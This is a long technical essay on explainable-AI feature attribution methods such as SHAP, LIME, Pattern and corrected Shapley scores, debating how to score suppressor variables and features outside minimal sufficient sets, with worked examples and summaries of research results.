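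A surrogate fitted to one-feature changes would put those two factors first. But it would fail in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so both would score zero, as savings and the guarantor do for the approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open. Anyone who uses the Shapley ranking has to explain why a method of dividing joint effects should decide which reasons people see, but no replacement rule follows from the purpose of the notice.

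### When several lists fit equally well

Choosing the surrogate class, the neighbourhood and the loss may not determine a single best list of scores. Suppose we compare the approved applicant only with an applicant who has none of the three features, and require the scores to account for the difference between them. Any three scores that add up to 1 then have zero infidelity, including (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and (0, 1, 0). Yeh and colleagues note that their formula for the best scores fails in this case because it requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse, and that completeness is then the only condition for minimising the loss.

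Correlated features cause the same difficulty. Some methods avoid artificial inputs by fitting the surrogate to real cases near the one they explain. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) lists MAPLE and SLISE as examples. Suppose income and savings always go together in the lender's records, and the model approves exactly those applicants who have both. A weight of 1 for income and 0 for savings fits these records perfectly, but so do 0 and 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and 5 and −4.

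A common remedy is ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. With a very small penalty, it selects coefficients that are both close to 1/2. Yeh and colleagues suggest similar repairs for their own formula and report that they work well in experiments. The repairs produce a stable answer, but the even split comes from the penalty and would be the same if the model used income alone.

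## Explaining the model or explaining the data

When income and savings always go together in the lender's records, it is impossible to tell from the records which one the model uses. Conversely, a model can use a feature that has no connection with the outcome (what actually happens, such as whether a borrower repays, rather than what the model predicts). Researchers disagree about whether such a feature may have a non-zero score. A doctor who reads that a patient's age scored −2 may think the score describes the disease, even if it describes only the model.

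### A useful feature that predicts nothing

Suppose a clinic estimates the severity Y of a disease from a marker in the blood. The marker rises with severity and also with age, but severity has nothing to do with age. Let Y and age D be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The features and the model are

$$X_1=Y+D\ \text{(marker)},\qquad X_2=D\ \text{(age)},\qquad f(x_1,x_2)=x_1-x_2.$$

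The model is always right, because it subtracts the part of the marker reading that comes from age. With the marker alone, the best estimate of severity is x₁/2, with a mean squared error of 1/2. With age alone, the best estimate is the average severity, with an error of 1. With both features, the error is 0. Age is therefore a suppressor variable, meaning that it predicts nothing by itself but improves the prediction when combined with the marker. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, with blood pressure in place of the marker, and add that lighting and weather can be suppressors in photographs.

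Age receives a non-zero Shapley value under both formulas for v(S). Under the marginal formula, v is 0 for the empty set, x₁ for the marker, −x₂ for age and x₁ − x₂ for both. Under the conditional formula, v is x₁/2 for the marker, because severity and age contribute equally to a typical reading. It is 0 for age, because age carries no information about severity. This gives

$$\phi_2^{\text{marginal}}=\tfrac12\bigl[-x_2+(x_1-x_2-x_1)\bigr]=-x_2,$$

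$$\phi_2^{\text{conditional}}=\tfrac12\Bigl[0+\bigl(x_1-x_2-\tfrac{x_1}{2}\bigr)\Bigr]=\tfrac{x_1}{4}-\tfrac{x_2}{2}.$$

For a patient with severity 1 and age 2, the marker reads 3 and the model returns 1. The marginal scores are 3 for the marker and −2 for age, and the conditional scores are 5/4 and −1/4. For a patient of exactly average age with a marker reading of 2, the marginal score for age is zero, but the conditional score is 1/2. Learning that this patient's age is average raises the estimate of severity from 1 to 2, and age gets half of that increase. So the conditional formula, which describes what an observer could infer from the records, can still give a nonzero score to a feature that is independent of the outcome.

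### The case for a zero

Haufe and colleagues hold that correct scores should have the statistical association property. A method has this property if every non-zero score it gives indicates a statistical association between that feature and the outcome:

$$\phi_j\neq 0\ \Longrightarrow\ X_j\not\perp Y.$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the stroke negates it. The requirement is one-way, so an associated feature may still score zero. Haufe and colleagues present it as a necessary condition for the purposes people usually have in mind, not as a complete definition of correctness.

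Their argument starts from those purposes. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may see the score of −2 and distrust a perfect model. One who doesn't know this may conclude that old age protects against the disease. A scientist looking for causes may waste an experiment on age. Advice based on the smallest change that alters the prediction can also go wrong. For the patient with a marker reading of 3 and an age of 2, the nearest input with an estimated severity of 0 has both values at 2.5, and neither change would make the patient healthier.

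A non-zero score for a protected attribute can be misleading too. In the marker example, the model's output equals Y, which is independent of age. A model that returned x₁/2 would use only the marker, but its output would have a correlation of 0.71 with age, and it would overestimate severity in older patients. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where a model may use an attribute to remove its influence from the other features.

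They also argue that no one can interpret a model's weights without knowing how its features are related. Suppose that at a second clinic the two features are independent and the outcome is X₁ − X₂. The best model is the same function as before, but X₂ is now associated with the outcome. A method that uses only the function must give X₂ the same score at both clinics. To have the statistical association property, it would have to give X₂ a score of zero at the first clinic, and therefore also at the second, where X₂ is informative. A method therefore needs information about the data to score X₂ differently at the two clinics.

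In an example built like this one, they state that intervening on the suppressor would not affect the model's output. That is true if the patient actually grows older, because the marker reading also rises and the two effects cancel, but changing only the age field in the model's input would change the output.

### Which methods give suppressors a score

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the scores for a slightly more general problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is the outcome plus noise, and the second is only noise. The two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best classifier decides by the sign of

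$$f(x)=\alpha\left(x_1-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2\right),$$

where α is a positive constant that fixes the overall scale. Unless c is zero, the classifier uses the second feature, although it is independent of the outcome. That feature's weight can be more than twice as large as the first feature's, so keeping only the highest-ranked features would not solve the problem.

Most of the methods they examined give the suppressor a non-zero score, including LIME, whose coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's slopes. The next table shows the results of some of these methods on the marker example. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures the rise in error. Pattern is the covariance between a feature and the model's output. FIRM (feature importance ranking measure) is the standard deviation of the model's average output given the feature.

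| Method | Marker | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (with sign) | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference 0 | x₁ | −x₂ |
| Shapley values, marginal | x₁ | −x₂ |
| Shapley values, conditional | 3x₁/4 − x₂/2 | x₁/4 − x₂/2 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| FIRM | 0.71 | 0 |

Shapley values can also give age a score of zero if v(S) measures something else, such as the share of the outcome's variance that the features in S explain. If researchers refit the model for every set, the marker alone explains half the variance and both features explain all of it, so age scores 1/4. If they keep the full model and credit each feature with its weight times its correlation with the outcome, age scores 0. Wilming and colleagues also find a nonzero score with refitting and zero without it. Their nonzero score is negative only because they hold the length of the weight vector fixed.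 Without that constraint, adding a feature cannot reduce the variance that the best model explains.

Pattern and FIRM succeed because they compare each feature with the output separately, using the joint distribution of the data. For the same reason, they can give nonzero scores to features that the model ignores. If the clinic also recorded a second marker, equal to severity plus unrelated noise, and the model ignored it, its Pattern score would be 1, the same as the first marker's. This score satisfies the statistical association property, because the second marker is associated with severity, but violates the functional null axiom.

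### A test on images

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) had earlier measured the problem on simulated images. The experiment used 100 data sets at each of five signal strengths. Every data set contained 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels from two classes. The class affected patches in the upper left and lower left corners. A random distractor, independent of the class, affected the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A classifier could therefore read the distractor from the upper right corner and subtract it from the upper left, as the clinic's model subtracts age from the marker.

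They trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each set and used the other 200 for validation. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. Only the pixels that the class affected counted as correct, so any importance assigned to the right half of an image was an error. The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct pixel has a larger absolute score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

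LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at a median AUROC of around 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. FIRM, Pattern, and Pattern's two extensions to neural networks (PatternNet and PatternAttribution) approached 1 when the signal was strongest. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave much higher scores to the upper right patch, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left patch, which contained only the signal.

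In a harder version, only the upper left patch contained the signal, so 8 of the 64 pixels were correct. The classifiers then had to rely more on the upper right corner to remove the distractor. The share of correct pixels among the highest-scoring ones fell significantly for the methods that had already given suppressors high scores.

The winning methods were more or less certain to succeed because, in linear data of this kind, the Pattern scores converge on the signal pattern that served as the ground truth. The heat maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution for a single image also closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the overall statistics of the training data dominate these maps. If so, the maps correctly locate the class information in the data set but explain little about why the model classified a particular image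 as it did.

### The case for a non-zero score

The opposing reply is that the clinic's model does use age, so a score of zero would misdescribe it. If a clerk enters the average age, 0, for the patient whose age is 2, the estimated severity rises from 1 to 3. If the clinic stopped recording age because its score was zero, and entered the average for everyone, the model's mean squared error would rise from 0 to 1. Guessing the average severity for every patient, without using the marker, would give the same error. Even a model refitted to the marker alone would have an error of 1/2.

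Tests that delete features and measure the loss of accuracy support this reply, since deleting age makes the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues consider this a defect because the tests don't account for how the data arise. But the tests correctly measure what happens when an input is missing, and some users need to know that.

In their report on the image experiment, Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging. They object that methods measuring this influence treat related features as if one could change without the other, and so query the model on cases unlike its training data. The objection is weaker for some purposes, such as checking how data entry errors affect the output. Older patients tend to have higher marker readings, but a clerk who enters the wrong age changes only that field.

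The formal requirements on the two sides are compatible. The functional null axiom forbids a non-zero score for a feature the model ignores, and the statistical association property forbids one for a feature unrelated to the outcome. A method could satisfy both by giving non-zero scores only to features that the model uses and that are associated with the outcome, which Wilming and colleagues suggest as a practical compromise. In the marker example, only the marker would have a non-zero score. Age would then have the same score as the patient's telephone number, so the clinic could no longer tell from the list which fields it can safely delete.

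The statistical association property also does not constrain the size of a score. If age had a correlation of 0.01 with severity, the best model would hardly change, but the property would now permit a score of −2 for age. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in the theoretical study that real suppressors can have some correlation with the outcome, and that the correct score is then unclear.

### Five notions of irrelevance

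The dispute becomes clearer in the terms of Raskutti and colleagues, who ask what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. Functional irrelevance concerns only the model's function. Their other notions concern the outcome:

- Marginal irrelevance: the feature is independent of the outcome.
- Conditional irrelevance: the feature is independent of the outcome once all the other features are known.
- Risk-based irrelevance: the best model in a chosen class has the same expected loss without the feature as with it.
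- Causal irrelevance: setting the feature to a different value by intervention leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged.

Write X₋ⱼ for the features other than j, R* for the lowest expected loss with all the features, R*₋ⱼ for the lowest without feature j, and do(·) for an intervention. Then the four conditions are, in order,

$$Y\perp X_j,\qquad Y\perp X_j\mid X_{-j},\qquad R^*_{-j}=R^*,$$

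$$P\bigl(Y\mid do(X_j=a)\bigr)=P\bigl(Y\mid do(X_j=b)\bigr)\ \text{for all}\ a,b.$$

A suppressor is marginally irrelevant but conditionally relevant. The statistical association property requires a score of zero for every marginally irrelevant feature, while the opposing reply requires a non-zero score for functionally relevant features. The table classifies five features under each notion.

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional | Risk-based | Functional | Causal |
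|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in the marker example | irrelevant | relevant | relevant | relevant | irrelevant |
| The marker | relevant | relevant | relevant | relevant | irrelevant |
| One switch of the two-switch lamp | irrelevant | relevant | relevant | relevant | irrelevant |
| One of two identical features whose average is the outcome | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | relevant | relevant |
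| A cause that acts only through another recorded feature | relevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | relevant |

The risk-based column assumes a flexible class of models, and the functional column assumes a model that matches how the outcome arises. The marker is causally irrelevant because severity raises the marker, not the other way round.

The lamp follows the exclusive-or (XOR) function: it is on when exactly one switch is on. If independent coin tosses set the switches, knowing the position of one leaves the chance that the lamp is on at 1/2. The statistical association property would therefore forbid a nonzero score for either switch, although the two together completely determine whether the lamp is on.

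This is a problem for one of Haufe and colleagues' own purposes. They describe the hope that attributions will reveal diseases caused by an interaction of several genes, which classical statistics might miss. If the interaction were as pure as the lamp's, no single gene would be associated with the disease, and a method with the property would have to give every gene a score of zero. In the report on the image experiment, Wilming and colleagues consider such complete cancellation rather irrelevant in practice, but they concede that the information in an image may lie entirely in the relations between its pixels. They leave definitions for such cases to later work.

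The lamp's causal entry is also odd, because the definition makes the switch causally irrelevant. Flipping the switch changes every lamp, but half of the lamps are on before and after, so the distribution stays the same. Raskutti and colleagues list features of this type as causally relevant in their simulations, which fits the ordinary meaning of "cause" but contradicts their definition.

### When the notions agree

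Raskutti and colleagues prove four results about when one kind of irrelevance implies another.

Functional and conditional irrelevance of a feature j coincide if the features determine the outcome exactly, the other features do not determine j, and the function and data meet technical conditions on smoothness and spread, respectively. Conditional independence then means that the output stays constant when only j varies, so the function ignores j wherever there are data. The marker example meets these conditions, and age is relevant in both senses.

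The second condition fails when features are duplicated. If a function averages two features that are always equal, it depends on both, but each is conditionally irrelevant given the other. Deleting either one loses no information, but deleting both loses all of it. So even when each feature in a list is conditionally irrelevant, deleting all of them together can still lose information.

Risk-based and conditional irrelevance coincide if the class of models can represent the true distribution of the outcome, with or without the feature, and if only that distribution minimizes the loss. They can differ when the class is too restricted. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, X₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, X₂ = X₁² and Y = X₂. Given X₁, the second feature adds no information. But a linear model cannot square X₁, so removing X₂ raises its mean squared error from 0 to 4/45, the error of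 always predicting the average. The two definitions can also differ under squared error, which depends only on how well a model predicts the mean and therefore misses a feature that affects only how widely outcomes vary.

Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide if an experimenter assigns the feature's values at random, as in a clinical trial, and every value under comparison can occur. Without randomisation, a feature can satisfy one definition but not the other, as the marker does. Conditioning on the other features does not remove this discrepancy. A drug that works only by lowering blood pressure is conditionally irrelevant once blood pressure is known, although it causes the improvement.

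The last, weaker result is that if a feature is independent of all the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance. The lamp, whose switches are independent of each other, shows that the reverse does not follow.

### What the methods test

Raskutti and colleagues classify methods by the notion of irrelevance they target, and ask separately whether a zero score establishes irrelevance in that sense. Many of these methods describe a whole data set or model rather than a single prediction. Correlation targets marginal irrelevance, but a zero correlation does not establish it. For example, if X has a standard normal distribution and Y = X², their correlation is zero although X determines Y. Mutual information, a general measure of dependence, is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

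The generalised covariance measure tests for conditional irrelevance. It predicts both the feature and the outcome from the other features, and checks whether the two prediction errors vary together. Knockoffs test for the same thing by adding an artificial copy of each feature, with the same correlations but no further information about the outcome, and checking whether the real feature does better than its copy. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) fits the model with and without the feature and compares the errors, so it directly measures risk-based relevance. In the marker example, age has a correlation of 0 with severity, a generalised covariance of −1/2 and a LOCO score of 1/2, and all three values are correct because they measure different properties.

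Shapley values of a model's error do not identify which features are irrelevant in the risk-based sense, even though both definitions use the same loss. Suppose X₁ affects X₂, which affects X₃, which affects the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ does not improve the prediction. But X₁ does improve predictions from sets that lack both X₂ and X₃, and the Shapley value averages over those sets too, so X₁ gets a nonzero value.

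To see how much these differences matter, Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten kinds of data, each with six structured features and twelve of pure noise. They kept each method's scores fixed and changed only the list of features that ought to score zero. The same scores could then look accurate under one notion and wrong under another:

- With the pairs of nearly identical features mentioned earlier, the high scores from Integrated Gradients, and similar ones from permutation importance, are correct for functional relevance and incorrect for conditional relevance. LOCO's low scores were hard to distinguish from those of pure noise.
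- When each useful feature had a correlated proxy that did not enter the response, correlation gave the proxies high scores. Knockoffs gave them scores near zero, more reliably in larger samples.
- In causal chains, SAGE, which computes Shapley values from the model's error, gave more importance to the earlier links than any other method did.

None of the ten contained a suppressor like age. The closest had pairs of features that worked like the lamp's switches. Correlation missed these features, but Integrated Gradients found them. LOCO should have found them in principle, but it failed because the fitted models had not learned the interaction. Partial dependence, a feature's average effect on the output, also seemed to succeed, although in theory it is flat for such features. This is probably because the scores were shares of a total and the methods worked on the true response function,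 which ignores the noise features, so even a tiny sampling error in the structured features would have made up the whole total.

### Matching the notion to the question

An auditor who asks whether a hiring model uses the field for sex is asking about functional relevance, but one who asks whether it recommends men and women at different rates is asking whether sex and the prediction are independent. This independence is known as demographic parity, and Raskutti and colleagues equate it with marginal irrelevance, applied to the prediction instead of the outcome. The clinic's two models show that answering one question doesn't answer the other. The model x₁/2 doesn't use age but gives older patients higher estimates, while x₁ − x₂ uses age but doesn't give them higher estimates.

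Engineers deciding which fields to check for errors should look at functional relevance, because the existing model will process whatever values it receives. If they are deciding whether to stop collecting a feature and refit the model, they should look at risk-based relevance instead.

In the search for a biomarker, a measurement that indicates a disease, the right notion of relevance depends on the biomarker's purpose. A test that doctors will use by itself has to be marginally relevant, so age is useless here and the statistical association property rightly excludes it. For an addition to existing tests, the right standard is conditional or risk-based relevance, and age is an excellent candidate because it removes all the error that the marker leaves. A target for treatment has to be causally relevant, which neither age nor the marker is.

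Raskutti and colleagues found such differences in real data on 461 tumours, 362 ductal and 99 lobular. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to distinguish the two types from 300 molecular measurements. Integrated Gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted probability changed sharply with its level, but knockoffs detected no link between beta-catenin and tumour type once the other measurements were known. Knockoffs gave high importance to one microRNA, a short molecule that regulates genes, although the model's average output hardly changed with its level. On this evidence, a laboratory looking for a measurement that adds information to the other 299 should follow up the microRNA before beta-catenin.

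## Do Shapley values misrank the features a prediction needs?

Shapley values and sufficient sets both come from keeping some feature values, varying the others and recording what happens to the prediction. Even so, the features in minimal sufficient sets often don't have the highest Shapley values. Since 2023, the computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues have argued that this makes Shapley values, as SHAP defines them, unfit to rank features.

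### Shapley values as average gains in sufficiency

Watson and colleagues proved that the two ideas are closely related for a model that outputs only 0 or 1. The average of a list of zeros and ones is the share of ones, so v(S) is the probability of an output of 1 when the features in S keep their values. If the prediction is 1, this is the probability of sufficiency (PS) of S:

$$v(S)=P\bigl(f(z)=1\mid z\ \text{keeps the values in}\ S\bigr)=PS(c_S,1).$$

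Here c_S is the condition that the case z keeps those values. In the loan example, v and PS are both 3/4 for income and 1/2 for savings. The Shapley value of 1/12 for savings is therefore the average amount by which keeping savings raises the probability that the kept features secure the approval.

If the prediction is 0, the probability of keeping it is 1 − v(S), so every gain changes sign. If the model returns a probability instead of a decision, v(S) averages those probabilities and no longer measures how often the decision stays the same.

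The average gain can be negative because keeping another feature can lower the probability of the prediction. It can also be positive for a feature that isn't necessary for any guarantee.

### A feature outside every minimal sufficient set

Suppose that either of two licences entitles a driver to rent a van, so that f = x₁ OR x₂, and a driver has only the first. The input is (1, 0), and in the reference distribution each feature is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, independently. The only minimal sufficient set is {x₁}. The four values are v(∅) = 3/4, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1/2 and v({1, 2}) = 1, which give

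$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(1-\tfrac34\bigr)+\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr]=\tfrac38,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac34\bigr)+(1-1)\Bigr]=-\tfrac18.$$

The missing licence scores −1/8, although the driver qualifies whether or not she has it.

The irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a decision tree with four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 when x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. The tree works like an alarm with a mute switch, x₁, and three sensors. The alarm sounds when the mute is off and exactly one sensor is triggered. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the mute is off and no sensor is triggered, so the alarm is silent.

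The three quiet sensors form the only minimal sufficient set, because they guarantee silence whatever the position of the mute switch. The switch's Shapley value is its average effect on v when it enters after zero, one, two or three of the sensors, and these four cases are equally likely in a random order.

| Sensors already kept | v without the switch | v with the switch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
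| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average change is 11/64, or about 0.172. The four scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, so each sensor gets −23/192, or about −0.120. Ranking the features by absolute value puts the switch first, although it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

### How often this happens

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features at all 16 inputs, a total of 1,048,544 function-input pairs. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set for the input, and irrelevant otherwise.

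| Conflict | Cases | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 781,696 | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 105,184 | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 43,008 | 11.9% |
| The same as the second row, and both scores have the same sign | 11,776 | 11.6% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all | 1,664 | 1.9% |

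The percentages make the problem look more common than it is for any one prediction, because a function counts if the conflict occurs at just one of its 16 inputs. Among all combinations of function and input, the conflict in the second row occurs in about one in ten, and the one in the last row in about one in 630. The count also gives equal weight to every possible function, most of which look nothing like a trained model. It proves that the conflicts occur in more than a few contrived functions, but it doesn't estimate how often SHAP users encounter them.

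### Reading the sign

A defender of Shapley values can point out that the values for the alarm's switch and sensors have opposite signs. Because the prediction is silence, reversing the signs gives the average gains in sufficiency, which are −0.172 for the switch and 0.120 for each sensor. The switch ranks last among the reasons for silence because an unmuted alarm is more likely to sound. Likewise, the missing licence does lower the average chance of qualifying.

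Marques-Silva and Huang reject this reply, arguing that the sign doesn't matter because the switch plays no part in whether the alarm sounds. They also point to cases in which both features have the same sign. This evidence is mixed, because their count combines cases where both features raise the chance of the prediction with cases where both lower it. If both lower it and the irrelevant feature lowers it more, a signed ranking still puts the relevant one higher.

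The answer is clearer if the lender also approves anyone who has neither adequate income nor savings, under a hardship scheme. For the applicant with income, savings and a guarantor, the minimal sufficient sets are still {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}. But having savings now rules out the hardship scheme, and the Shapley values are 1/3 for income, 1/12 for the guarantor and −1/24 for savings. Favourite colour, which the model ignores, scores 0, so it ranks above savings in a signed list. Neither the signed nor the absolute ranking reliably separates the features in minimal sufficient sets from the rest.

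### What "important" means

The two sides disagree about whether a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set is unimportant. They have no reason to disagree about the preceding results, which are arithmetic.

Zero is the right score for the second licence if a clerk has to justify renting the van to the driver. The first licence is enough to qualify her, and mentioning the second would only confuse people. But an employer who has not yet seen the first licence, and learns that she lacks the second, should lower the chance that she qualifies from 3/4 to 1/2. A score of zero would hide this change. The Shapley value of −1/8 averages the clerk's 0 and the employer's −1/4, as 1/12 averaged the two situations for the savings.

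*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) calls scores "misleading" if an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score or a relevant feature can get a score of zero. Shapley values are provably misleading by that definition. This doesn't show that they lead people to make worse decisions, which only experiments with people could test.

The critics have a stronger case against some claims made for Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who promoted Shapley values for explaining classifiers and wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is true if "influence" means that adding the feature changes v(S) for some set S. But a reader could take it to mean that every feature with a non-zero score helped to secure the prediction, which is false for the licence and the mute switch.

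The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls the most extreme form of such criticism "explainability perfectionism" and treats the objections mainly as guidance for research. That is a fair reply to the demand that people stop using SHAP altogether, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know which features guaranteed a decision, because a more accurate estimate of the same Shapley values wouldn't tell them.

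### Changing the value function

In their 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function v and no longer reject Shapley values as such. They show the problem with a small regression tree whose output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, the output is −1/2 if x₂ is 0 and 3/2 if x₂ is 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, yet its Shapley value is 0, while x₂ has a Shapley value of 1/4. Fixing x₁ at 1 raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if x₁ is fixed first and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if x₂ is fixed first, so the two effects cancel.

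This cancellation can also occur when the output has no sudden jumps. A later overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), gives a continuous model in which the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 1/2.

The overview also includes a classifier with the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. Its only relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0, while its two irrelevant features have values of 1/12 and −1/2. These values are computed by averaging the class numbers, which makes no sense if the numbers are only names. Renaming class 7 as class 10 would change the relevant feature's value from 0 to −1/6 without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

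The mildest fix replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. The value function is then the probability that the prediction stays the same, which is the probability of sufficiency for the actual prediction. Létoffé and colleagues tested this version on six small decision trees with a total of 112 inputs. Ordinary SHAP gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one at 43 of those inputs, and the modified version never did. But when a model that outputs only 0 or 1 predicts 1, the scores don't change, so the missing licence still scores −1/8.

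The full repair gives credit only for guarantees:

$$v_{\text{suff}}(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if}\ S\ \text{is sufficient}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If features are added one at a time, in any order, exactly one of them completes a sufficient set. A feature's corrected score is the share of orders in which it does this. For the van, the first licence scores 1 and the second 0. For the alarm, each sensor scores 1/3 and the switch 0. For the original loan rule, income scores 2/3, and savings and the guarantor score 1/6 each. These loan scores equal the ordinary Shapley values computed against an applicant with none of the three.

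Létoffé and colleagues prove that a corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. If adding a feature makes a set sufficient, the enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient set that includes this feature, so adding an irrelevant feature never makes a set sufficient. A relevant feature does so when it is added to the other members of its minimal set, and this gives it a positive contribution. Sufficient sets remain sufficient as they grow, so no negative contribution can cancel the positive one.

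The construction comes from the study of voting, where the Shapley–Shubik index measures a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the scores are the same if we give credit for sets that can flip the prediction instead of sets that guarantee it, so the same scores help explain both why the model made this prediction and why it didn't make a different one.

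### What the repair leaves out

Under the corrected scores, a set of features that preserves the prediction in 99.9% of cases counts as worthless. For example, a model could have 20 yes-or-no features, all equal to 1 at the input being explained. Suppose it returns x₁ unless exactly two of the other 19 features are 0, in which case it returns 0. With x₁ kept at 1, only 171 of the 524,288 possible inputs are exceptions, so x₁ alone preserves the prediction 99.97% of the time.

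A guarantee, however, requires x₁ and at least 18 of the other features. Feature x₁ completes a sufficient set only if it is added last or second to last, so its corrected score is 2/20. Its ordinary Shapley value is about 0.45 out of a total of 0.50, so the correction lowers its share of the credit from about 90% to 10%. This is right for someone who needs a guarantee, but most people who ask what drove the prediction would want to hear about x₁.

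For numerical predictions, whether a feature is relevant also depends on how close two outputs must be to count as the same. In 2024, Létoffé and colleagues set this tolerance at 0.5 for their regression tree. Under their definition, an output of 3/2 then counts as the same as 1, so x₂ = 1 is sufficient by itself and therefore relevant. Their example treats x₂ as irrelevant, which is correct only with a smaller tolerance. The 2026 overview requires the outputs to be equal. The corrected scores are 1/2 and 1/2 with a tolerance of 0.5, and 1 and 0 with any smaller tolerance.

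Knowing which features should score zero also doesn't determine the other features' scores. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations (2023)* studies three other scoring rules from the literature on voting and responsibility. Each uses only the minimal sufficient sets, and the approved applicant has two of these.

| Rule | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
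| Deegan–Packel: divide each minimal set's credit equally, then average over the sets | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Holler–Packel: count the minimal sets that contain the feature | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility: 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set that contains the feature | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All four rules give favourite colour a score of zero. The last rule scores savings as high as income, even though a guarantor can replace savings and nothing can replace income. We can't tell by logic alone which list is right.

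### The cost of corrected scores

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation for most models. Algorithms can compute the ordinary values in polynomial time for one restricted class of logical circuits, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected values is NP-hard even for this class. They can compute the corrected values in time polynomial in the size of a complete table of inputs and outputs, but a table for 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion rows. The 2026 overview reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for corrected scores in general.

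The critics' software, nuSHAP, therefore samples random orders of the features. It still has to check whether each set of features is sufficient, which is fast for some types of models but not for complex ones such as neural networks. For these, nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, and counts a set as sufficient if no sampled input with the same values for those features gets a different prediction.

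This shortcut weakens the guarantee that made the scores attractive. Suppose the sample is the lender's own records, and every applicant has a different telephone number. No other record shares the approved applicant's number, so the number alone counts as sufficient and gets a positive score, even though the model ignores it. Samples that mix values from different records make such errors less likely, but they can still miss a rare input that would show a set of features isn't sufficient.

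The overview compares nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular data sets and a set of handwritten digits, using the same sampled inputs for both. It measures agreement between the rankings with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives most weight to the top three features. The mean overlap ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for a small iris data set. Létoffé and colleagues report "essentially no correlation" between the tools. That description is too strong for the iris data but fair for most of the larger data sets. The result confirms that the choice of value function matters in practice, but it can't show which ranking is better, because the tools estimate different quantities.

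Neither method was faster on both datasets. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281, while on the irises nuSHAP took 1.5 seconds and SHAP took almost no time. Approximate corrected scores can therefore be computed in a practical amount of time, at least relative to a sample.

### Do the axioms justify the averaging?

Both kinds of score average over all feature orderings with equal weight. The usual justification is that only Shapley values satisfy a short list of axioms. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) doubt that these axioms suit explanations. They focus on additivity, which requires that adding two value functions also adds their scores. A game theory textbook they cite calls this axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others.

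Without additivity, other rules become possible, such as giving null players zero and dividing the total equally among everyone else. This rule would give the approved applicant's income, savings and guarantor 5/24 each, which is less informative than their Shapley values of 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. Kumar and colleagues grant that additivity is reasonable for additive models. Additivity also has a clear meaning when a model averages the outputs of many decision trees, because each feature's score for the whole model is the average of its scores for the trees.

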